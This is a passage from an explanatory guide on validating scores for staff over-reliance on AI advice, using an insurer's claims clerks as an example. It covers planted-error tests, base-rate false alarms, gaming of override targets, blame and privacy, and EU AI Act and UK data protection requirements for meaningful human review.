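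Workload is a harder problem because it may cause real over-reliance. If busy clerks stop checking the advice, a score that rises with the caseload is accurate, but a manager would be wrong to read it as a trait of the clerks. The insurer can measure the effect of workload by planting errors at random times and comparing the same clerks' results in busy and quiet weeks. If a clerk's score depends mostly on the week, it is a poor basis for judging her, and the insurer has a reason to hire more staff.

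*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, shows how hard it can be to detect such an effect. It found automation bias in about 7 per cent of cases. The bias was more severe when time was short, but the study found no effect of time pressure on how often it occurred. The researchers acknowledge that they may have had too few cases to detect an effect on frequency. An insurer that finds no effect of workload should check how large an effect it could have missed.

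Other irrelevant influences affect only some people. In Messick's example, a test of subject knowledge requires so much reading that poor readers do badly even if they know the subject. Similarly, if the insurer asks clerks to explain their decisions in writing, those working in their second language may seem not to have thought about the claim. The insurer can ask some of them the same questions orally. If they explain their decisions well, the written test was partly measuring their command of the language.

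### Known changes and later errors

According to Messick, studies of how scores respond to a deliberate change are probably more informative than correlations. In a practice system, the insurer could ask 20 clerks to accept all advice without reading the files, and another 20 to check every recommendation against the policy. A score that can't separate these groups does not measure over-reliance. Cabitza and colleagues' measure of appropriate reliance might fail this test, since staff who follow all the advice can score "excellent". But passing is only a minimum requirement, because hardly any real clerk behaves like either group.

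A more realistic test is to train a random half of the teams to recognise the claims on which the AI does badly. If their scores don't improve, either the training didn't work or the score didn't pick up its effect. The insurer can't tell which unless it already knows that the training works, and Raees and Papangelis found few methods that reliably do. In their review, seven studies reported that an intervention improved people's reliance, five reported a negative effect and six reported no clear effect.

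The most useful test for a manager is whether today's scores predict which teams will miss more AI errors later. The insurer can calculate the scores for one quarter, then have auditors examine a random sample of each team's claims from the next. If the teams with the worst scores don't miss a larger share of the AI's errors than the other teams, the score doesn't help the manager choose which teams to inspect. The score should also predict missed errors better than a simpler measure, such as caseload, because otherwise the insurer could use the simpler measure instead.

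Two mistakes can spoil this test. If auditors examine more claims from teams with bad scores, they will find more errors there even if all teams are equally careful. And if managers see the scores and send the teams with the worst ones for training, those teams may improve, which would make a valid score look like a poor predictor. Managers should therefore not see the scores until the test is over.

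The outcome also has to be the one that matters. Jacobs and Wallach discuss software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a measure of need. But Black patients had less access to care, so their past costs were lower than those of white patients with similar needs. In one such model, only 18 per cent of the patients selected were Black. An insurer that validates its score against upheld complaints could make a similar mistake, because customers who don't know how to complain would hardly affect the result.

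### What asking for an initial decision does

Asking people for an initial decision, as RAIR and RSR require, may itself change how much they rely on the AI. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 asked people to decide first and four showed the advice from the start (some did both). *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment on advice from a language model, had participants answer first, arguing that showing the advice with the question gives people less reason to engage with the task and can lead to "artificially high over-reliance rates".

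Whether those rates are artificial depends on the workplace. If the insurer's software shows the recommendation as soon as a clerk opens a claim, the experiment that also shows it immediately is more realistic, and asking for an answer first makes the rate artificially low. Asking first may also hide the clerks the insurer most wants to find, those who have stopped forming their own view.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's results from the start, while the others recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing them and could then revise it. Those who decided first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their diagnosis when the AI's results differed from it. They took about as long as the others and found the AI less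 useful.

The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its advice first did only marginally better than those who made an initial decision, because they also followed its mistakes. Asking for an initial decision therefore seems to reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. The study had 19 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and the effect was minimal for critical or life-threatening findings.

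Fogliato and colleagues report that earlier experiments with lay people gave mixed results: one found that deciding first slightly improved predictions, one found that it reduced reliance on wrong advice, and one found no difference. Assuming a fixed effect and subtracting it from the score would therefore be wrong.

The insurer can measure how asking for an initial decision affects its own staff. It asks for one on a random half of claims, plants the same errors in both halves, and compares the pass-through rates, which it can calculate whether or not staff decide first. If staff let through 60 per cent of planted errors when they decide first and 75 per cent when they don't, the 60 per cent understates how often they let errors through in ordinary work. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 150 planted errors in each half. The measure might still rank teams correctly if asking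 for an initial decision has a similar effect on all of them.

The review gives other reasons not to apply laboratory figures directly to an office. In 20 of the 22 studies the participants were novices, and in seven the AI was simulated. Raees and Papangelis also report that 45 per cent of the studies used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. A paid volunteer judging an unfamiliar case has little knowledge to help them question the AI and little to lose if it is wrong. The formulas may still be useful in an office, but the insurer should not treat the average from such experiments as normal for claims staff.

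### How many of the flagged teams over-rely

Even a fairly accurate score raises many false alarms when over-reliance is uncommon. Suppose a large insurer has 200 teams, of which 20 over-rely. The insurer's score flags 80 per cent of the teams that over-rely (its sensitivity) and leaves 80 per cent of the other teams unflagged (its specificity).

| | Over-rely | Do not over-rely | All teams |
|---|---|---|---|
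| Flagged | 16 | 36 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 144 | 148 |
| All | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Only 16 of the 52 flagged teams (31 per cent) over-rely, because teams that don't over-rely outnumber those that do by nine to one. If half of the 200 teams over-relied, the same score would flag 100 teams, 80 of them correctly. A vendor that tested its score on equal numbers of both kinds of team could therefore truthfully report that 80 per cent of its flags were correct, but most flags would still be wrong for a buyer where only one team in ten over-relies.

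The score is good enough for deciding which teams to test first. If the insurer gives planted-error tests to the 52 flagged teams, it will find 16 of the 20 that over-rely, whereas 52 teams chosen at random would include about five. It could also offer the flagged teams a short training course that is harmless to those who don't need it. It should not cut bonuses or discipline anyone because of a flag, since 36 of the flagged teams do not over-rely. It also should not tell its board that 26 per cent of its teams over-rely, because the true figure is 10 per cent.

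A second test makes a flag more reliable if its mistakes differ from the first test's. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent, it would flag about 20 of the 52 teams again, and about 13 of those (64 per cent) would over-rely. That may justify a long conversation with the team, but still not a penalty. If both tests used the same log, they would probably share many false alarms, and the second would add much less.

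### A validation plan

An organisation with six teams can't do all of this. Messick considers none of these kinds of evidence indispensable, but he requires a good argument for leaving one out. A small firm might skip the test of prediction, for example, and use the score only to choose topics for training. For a larger organisation like the insurer, a workable plan has six steps.

1. **State the use.** The insurer might write that it will use the score to choose up to 50 teams a year for planted-error tests, and will not use it for pay or dismissal.
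2. **Fix the analysis beforehand.** Before anyone sees the data, the insurer writes down its definition of over-reliance, the indicators, the weights, the cut-off and the cases it will exclude. It also decides what result would make it abandon the score, such as flagged teams letting through less than 10 percentage points more planted errors than the others.
3. **Pilot the score.** A few teams try it for a month or two, and nobody acts on the results. This is the time to ask clerks about strange scores, check that raters agree, and look for faults in the software. Wallach and colleagues give the example of a bug that leaves one indicator out of the total.
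4. **Compare it with planted-error results.** The insurer tests flagged and unflagged teams with the same errors, and the people who run the tests should not know which teams are flagged. If the score already includes planted-error results, the insurer has to remove them first, or it will be comparing the test with itself.
5. **Test it on new teams.** A cut-off chosen to fit the pilot teams will partly fit their peculiarities, so it will usually do worse elsewhere. The new sample also has to be large enough. If the score flags 16 of 20 teams that over-rely, the 95 per cent interval for its sensitivity still runs from about 58 to 92 per cent.
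6. **Repeat the checks after each change of model.** A new version of the AI makes different errors and may present its advice differently, so the old results no longer establish that the score works. The insurer can begin with new planted errors in a random sample of teams, and stop using the score if it no longer separates those that catch the errors from those that don't.

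## What happens when an organisation uses the score

A score that passed every check in a pilot can stop being valid once people's bonuses depend on it. During the pilot, a clerk had no reason to open a file she did not intend to read. If the insurer then rewards clerks for opening files, she may open them without reading them, so opening a file becomes weaker evidence that she read it. Whether scoring does more good than harm depends partly on how the organisation uses the results.

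### The case for counting

Employers are often wrong about how their staff use automated advice. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, looked at employers that use automated tools to score job applicants. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most of these employers thought the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and picked the candidates. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants. In one case study, a manager had been trained to review every score, but she concentrated on the applicants the tool had marked green and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them.

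The employer's written policy would not have revealed this, and an average review time might have hidden it. If the manager spends ten minutes on each of 100 green applications and five seconds on each of 600 red ones, her average is 90 seconds, which may look acceptable even though she barely read the 600 applications she rejected. The insurer should likewise calculate its indicators separately for approvals and refusals, because a wrong refusal harms a customer who may never complain.

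With figures, the insurer can also compare results before and after a change. If every team lets through more errors in busy weeks than in quiet ones, the caseload is a more likely cause than careless clerks. This may be the best reason for staff to want a score, because without one the insurer will probably blame whoever signed the wrong decision.

The ICO found rubber-stamping by examining how managers worked, without using a reliance score. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that regulators cannot enforce rules effectively without precise metrics for when and where over-reliance occurs. A regulator or an employer does need to count cases to find out how common the problem is, or whether it is getting worse.

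### Over-reliance among reported AI incidents

Ibrahim and colleagues tried to count incidents of over-reliance themselves. They gave three language models the titles and descriptions of 1,339 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They counted an incident as over-reliance only if all three models classified it that way, and 147 incidents (11 per cent) met this standard.

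One of the researchers then classified 100 of the incidents without knowing the models' answers, and agreed with the models on 78 (kappa 0.53, moderate agreement). Ibrahim and colleagues write that the models had labelled half of these 100 incidents as over-reliance, but their published results show only 37. The researcher agreed with 26 of those 37 labels and classified 11 of the other 63 incidents as over-reliance.

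These figures suggest that 11 per cent is too low. If the researcher was right and the same rates hold for the whole database, about 103 of the 147 labelled incidents are real cases, and the models missed about 208 more among the remaining 1,192. That would make about 311 real cases, or 23 per cent of the database. The estimate is rough, because it depends on 11 incidents, one person's judgement and a sample that doesn't match its description. Ibrahim and colleagues consider the labels good enough to describe trends, but say that stronger claims would need more human raters and a larger sample.

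Even a perfect count of incidents would not show how often people over-rely on AI. Incidents reach the database only if somebody notices harm and reports it, so the database leaves out a clerk who accepts advice without reading it when the advice happens to be right. It is also unlikely to include many cases of under-reliance, because when a doctor ignores a correct AI warning and the patient suffers, people will probably call it a medical error, not an AI incident. The analysis gives organisations a reason to look for over-reliance, but they would have to check their own records to find out whether their staff over-rely on AI.

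### A quota for overrides

People who know they are being scored can change the score without changing what it was meant to measure. Suppose the insurer's manager decides that 85 overrides in 1,000 claims are too few and sets a target of 150. Her staff are no better than before at spotting the AI's errors, so they meet the target by randomly choosing 65 of the 915 recommendations they would have accepted and overriding those too.

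Only 70 of those 915 recommendations are wrong, so on average about 5 of the 65 reversals (65 × 70 ÷ 915) correct an error, and the other 60 turn a right decision into a wrong one. The number of right decisions falls from 875 to 820, and accuracy from 87.5 to 82 per cent.

The target can do harm even if the staff don't cheat. The table shows what happens if they choose the extra overrides more skilfully.

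| How staff choose the 65 extra overrides | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5 | 60 | 82.0% |
| As well as they choose their present overrides | 23 | 42 | 85.6% |
| Only where the AI is wrong | 65 | 0 | 94.0% |

Currently, 30 of the staff's 85 overrides correct an error. If the extra overrides were right equally often, accuracy would still fall. The target would raise accuracy only if more than half of the extra overrides were right, which would require staff to find errors more than six times as often as they would by chance.

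In the random case, the share of right advice that staff reject rises from 6.1 to 12.8 per cent. The error pass-through rate would not reveal this damage. It improves slightly, from 70 to 65 per cent, because staff happen to reverse five more of the AI's errors. An organisation that sets any target for catching errors should therefore also track how often staff reject right advice.

Other indicators are just as easy to manipulate. A clerk can leave a file open while she makes coffee, add a sentence to the AI's draft so that it no longer counts as a copy, or change a payment of €4,200 to €4,199. A test with planted errors is harder to manipulate, provided that clerks can't tell which errors were planted and the test also includes correct advice. To do well, a clerk has to reject the wrong advice and accept the correct advice, which is what the insurer wants her to do anyway.

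### What targets did in practice

Robodebt staff had targets for the number of debt notices, Cigna's doctors had scorecards that tracked their speed, and some managers in Poland's job centres discouraged overrides. According to EDPS, the Robodebt staff had the power in theory to override the automated notices, and understood enough to do so. As People Managing People explains, the incentive in Poland was that only an override created a record that a manager would have to answer for.

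These cases became known because something had gone wrong, so they show that targets and scrutiny can undermine oversight, but not how often this happens. None of the three organisations set a target for catching errors, so a defender of scoring could reply that they measured the wrong thing and that measuring missed errors would have exposed the problem.

An experiment reported by People Managing People suggests that setting a target can also lead to misconduct that the manager didn't ask for. Researchers led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development paid people more for reporting higher die rolls. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. When they wrote explicit rules for a machine to do the reporting, about 75 per cent asked for honest reports. When they only had to set the machine's dial somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12 per cent asked for honest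 reports, and 16 per cent did in a follow-up study. A manager who demands 150 overrides similarly sets a goal and leaves the method to others. The comparison is loose, because the people in the experiment were instructing machines and could earn at most sixty cents.

The best evidence that rewarding good decisions need not distort behaviour comes from Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment. A bonus for right answers, combined with feedback, made people reject more wrong advice but not more right advice. However, few employers find out which decisions were right in time to offer similar bonuses and feedback.

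### The burden on staff

Every indicator takes up working time or reduces privacy. If a clerk needs two minutes to write a reason for each claim, writing reasons for all 1,000 claims takes 33 hours, almost a full working week for one person. Writing them for a random tenth of the claims takes a little over three hours.

ICO's *Human review*, part of a toolkit for checking AI systems, asks organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. The log is useful, but if only overrides require a reason, the clerk can save two minutes by accepting the advice, which would discourage the overrides the insurer wants to measure. The ICO also wants reviewers to be able to explain both acceptances and rejections (*Guidance on AI and data protection*, 2023). Asking for reasons on a random sample of all decisions would fit that guidance and remove the incentive to agree.

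Records of what people do at work can also cause harm if they are leaked or reused. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, note that audit logs improve accountability but create privacy risks. A log of opened documents would show when a clerk took her breaks and how slowly she worked after an illness. Customers' privacy is also at risk, because an auditor who replays a clerk's decisions sees the customers' medical reports. The EDPS advises institutions to hide sensitive data that reviewers don't need, and auditors could follow the same rule.

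Most of this burden comes from measuring everyone all the time. The insurer needs a few hundred well-chosen cases a year to find out whether an office over-relies on the AI, and it can delete the details once it has calculated the rates. Recording every click makes sense only if the insurer wants to compare individuals, and its data are seldom good enough for that.

### Blame for the last person to sign

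An over-reliance score directs attention to the person who used the AI. The clerk who accepted the wrong advice is named in the log, but the people who chose the software, set the caseload and designed the screen are not. EDPS warns that adding a human to an automated process should not be used to deflect accountability. Its examples include the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. American accident investigators found that her distraction had kept her from acting in time, but also that Uber's system did too little to ensure that drivers kept watching. An over-reliance score for the driver would have been very poor, and accurate, but it would not have measured the failings in Uber's system.

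A score can also clear staff of blame if the organisation breaks it down by cause. Suppose twenty clerks at an insurer each receive the same five planted errors. If all of them miss the error in an invoice total that the screen shows only after two clicks, the insurer should change the screen. If one clerk misses all five and the others miss one each, the insurer has a reason to talk to that clerk. The overall pass-through rate doesn't show which of these happened, so managers who see only that rate will tend to blame staff.

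The ICO likewise says that senior leaders, data scientists and business owners, not only reviewers, have to play an active part in ensuring meaningful human input. The EDPS checklist advises institutions to respond to failures with "systemic reviews, not scapegoating", and to investigate the underlying causes.

### Good scores for bad systems

A good score can also do harm, because managers may rely on vigilant staff instead of a sound system. Suppose one AI errs in 30 per cent of claims and staff let through 10 per cent of its errors. Another errs in 5 per cent of claims and staff let through 60 per cent of its errors. In both cases, 30 errors per 1,000 claims get past the staff. The first team has a much better score, but the insurer is paying it to correct 270 errors that a better system wouldn't make.

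EDPS describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments and in some cases suggested unsafe or incorrect ones. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch its errors, but many doctors lacked the time, the tools or the understanding to challenge it. EDPS concludes in its checklist that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly, an institution should not put it into use until it has fixed the problem. A high override rate may therefore be both a sign of vigilant staff and a reason to withdraw the AI.

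Prégent and Grinbaum report a related criticism of ethics checklists, that people may believe they have met a requirement because they have ticked every box. A score may mislead people in this way even more easily, because it looks like a measurement. Reporting the AI's own error rate next to the staff's score makes this mistake harder to make.

### What the score leaves out

The ICO calls the tendency to over-rely on quantifiable measures and neglect qualitative ones "measurability bias". The insurer can count overrides more easily than it can judge whether a refusal letter gives the customer a reason she can contest, so managers may pay less attention to the quality of the letters once they have an override chart.

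The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments, summarised by EDPS, with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some participants received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce discrimination, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. A log of their decisions might contain many overrides, but a reliance score based on that number would not show whether they had corrected discrimination.

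The insurer should add a measure of fairness, for instance by calculating the error pass-through rate separately for different groups of customers, but some things will always go unmeasured. It can also have an experienced colleague read twenty complete files each quarter and write a page about them, and give that page the same prominence in the report as the figures. Stopping measurement would not protect the neglected qualities either. ICO's employers had no reliance scores, and their managers still neglected the low-scoring applicants.

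### What the law asks for

European law requires human oversight in some cases but does not define a way to score it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The purpose of this oversight, as quoted by the Dutch data protection authority in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output, stop it and remain aware of automation bias.

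Article 26 sets out duties for deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. They must also monitor how the system works, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and inform workers and their representatives before using the system at the workplace. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

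Using AI to settle car claims is probably not a high-risk use, since the Act's list mentions insurance only for risk assessment and pricing of life and health policies. But the list also includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, so an insurer that uses AI to score its clerks for over-reliance may face stricter duties for the scoring system than for the AI that advises on claims.

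Data protection law treats a decision without meaningful human involvement as solely automated, and gives people additional rights when such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. UK law now contains this test explicitly in its general rules and in its rules for law enforcement (*Automated individual decision-making*, 2018, as amended). The new regime dates from 5 February 2026 (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). The ICO published draft guidance for consultation on 31 March and plans to use it for a statutory code of practice (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). In the Netherlands, final guidance of 23 July 2025 requires human assessors to consider all relevant factors, not only those the algorithm used (Digital Policy Alert, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*).

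In its 2023 guidance, the ICO calls analysis of how often and why reviewers accept or reject AI output a key part of monitoring. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. An override rate of 2 per cent is therefore not a breach if the files show that clerks examined each claim. An organisation with a rate of 15 per cent would still need evidence that clerks examined the claims where they accepted the output, because the ICO expects meaningful involvement in every decision that an organisation wants to keep outside the rules on solely automated decisions.

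Reviewers can also be accurate without meeting the legal test. The ICO says that if reviewers can use only the data that the AI used, their review may not be meaningful, because they are arguably not considering additional factors. A clerk who catches every AI error by reading the same documents could therefore fail the test. It could be met by a colleague who phones the garage, even if that colleague then makes a mistake.

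Both regulators name some of the indicators in this guide as evidence. The AI Act's articles do not.

| Evidence | EDPS checklist | ICO's advice on human review | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override counts | Yes | Yes, with reasons | Not named |
| Review times | Average reaction time | Only a manageable caseload | Not named |
| Planted errors | Yes, if they harm nobody | As an option ("mystery shopping") | Not named |
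| Tests without the AI | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| A composite score or pass mark | No | No | No |

The ICO tells organisations to keep risk within "target levels" and to act when results exceed them, but lets them choose the levels. DLA Piper, a law firm, considers the EDPS checklist timely for companies too, and thinks the difficult part is turning the legal concepts into a process that an organisation can carry out, document and improve. None of these texts supports a vendor's claim that a reliance score of 0.8 satisfies the law, because none contains that number.

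### Four uses and the evidence each needs

Figures that are adequate for one purpose can be useless for another, mainly because a mistake does more harm in some uses than in others.

| Use | Evidence needed | Cost if the score is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting an inquiry | The score finds over-reliance more often than choosing teams at random | A few hours of a team's time |
| Redesigning a workflow | A fair comparison shows that the new design improves decisions | An unhelpful change, usually reversible |
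| Approving a deployment | People and AI together meet a standard set beforehand, including on cases where the AI does badly | Harm to many customers |
| Judging an employee | Enough comparable cases for that person, with workload and design ruled out | An unfair penalty, and colleagues who hide their mistakes |

A rough score is enough to start an inquiry, as long as everyone treats it as a reason to ask questions and not as proof of over-reliance. Even a fairly accurate score can flag more teams that don't over-rely than teams that do, but in an inquiry a false alarm leads to little more than a conversation.

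An organisation that redesigns a workflow needs evidence that the redesign caused any change in the score. If the insurer shows a warning next to doubtful advice and the pass-through rate falls, the rate may have fallen only because that month's claims were easier. The insurer should show the warning to a random half of the clerks and plant the same errors for both groups. It doesn't need to know whether any individual clerk is careful, because luck largely averages out across the groups.

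Before approving a deployment, the insurer has to decide what the human check should prevent. An average score is a poor guide if some errors could ruin a customer. To be 95 per cent confident that staff miss fewer than one in a hundred severe errors, the insurer needs them to catch 299 planted ones without a miss. Staff who let through 70 per cent of errors fall far short of that, so the insurer would need another safeguard for cases where an error could be severe, such as a payment limit or a second system that checks the first. It also needs to compare the result with the real alternative, which may be staff alone or an AI that decides ordinary claims by itself.

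#### Judging one clerk

Scores for individuals need far more data than an office produces. Suppose the average clerk lets through 70 per cent of planted errors, and the insurer wants an 80 per cent chance of recognising a clerk whose true rate is 85 per cent. That clerk would have to receive about 64 planted errors. If she decides 50 claims a week and one claim in 200 contains a planted error, that takes almost five years. By then she, the AI or the claims will have changed. Even with that much data, the usual statistical test would wrongly identify an average clerk as worse than average 2.5 per cent of the time. In a group of twenty average clerks, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the test would wrongly identify at least one.

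A manager who cuts a clerk's bonus because of a low score may be relying too heavily on the score, the same kind of fault she is punishing. If she applies it without considering whether it is right, her decision has no meaningful human involvement and would count as solely automated under the UK rules. The clerk would be entitled to contest the decision if its effect on them is significant enough.

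The insurer can still act on an individual clerk's conduct without using a score. If the log shows that a clerk approved forty injury claims in two minutes without opening a document, the insurer has direct evidence to put to her. If she has no good explanation, it can respond as it would to any other neglect of duty.

### Who sees the results and what happens next

Each clerk should see her own results. The people who run the tests need individual results too, but line managers can usually do their work with team figures. The insurer should set a minimum team size for these figures, because in a team of two, each clerk can work out the other's result from the average and her own.

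The designers of the AI and the screen need to know which kinds of error staff miss, but should not be given staff names. Senior managers should see the rates along with the caseload and the AI's error rate, since they control staffing and purchasing. The EDPS and the ICO both advise organisations to report such results to management. Staff representatives should see the same report. If the insurer promises not to use individual data for discipline, it should do so in writing, because the managers who made the promise may leave.

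If the result is poor, the insurer should first protect customers. It can have a second person review the riskiest decisions for a few weeks, and reopen past claims if an audit has found real errors in them. The ICO suggests temporarily increasing human scrutiny when results go beyond target levels, and suspending an automated system if its mistakes are serious or frequent. The EDPS wants operators to have the authority to stop the whole system, without risk of reprisal, when they suspect a systemic fault.

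Then the insurer can look for the cause, starting with the explanations that affect the most people:

1. Is the figure right, or did a software update change what the log records?
2. Has the AI, or the mix of claims, changed since the last test?
3. Did staff have enough time, and could they see the evidence that contradicted the advice?
4. Would they have faced trouble for overriding it?
5. Do they know where the AI tends to fail?

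If the answers suggest that the caseload is the problem, training will not help, and the insurer has to hire people, slow the work down or stop claiming that a human checks each decision. The last option is uncomfortable but sometimes legitimate. The ICO gives employers a similar choice. They can ensure that a person is meaningfully involved in each decision about each candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards the law requires.
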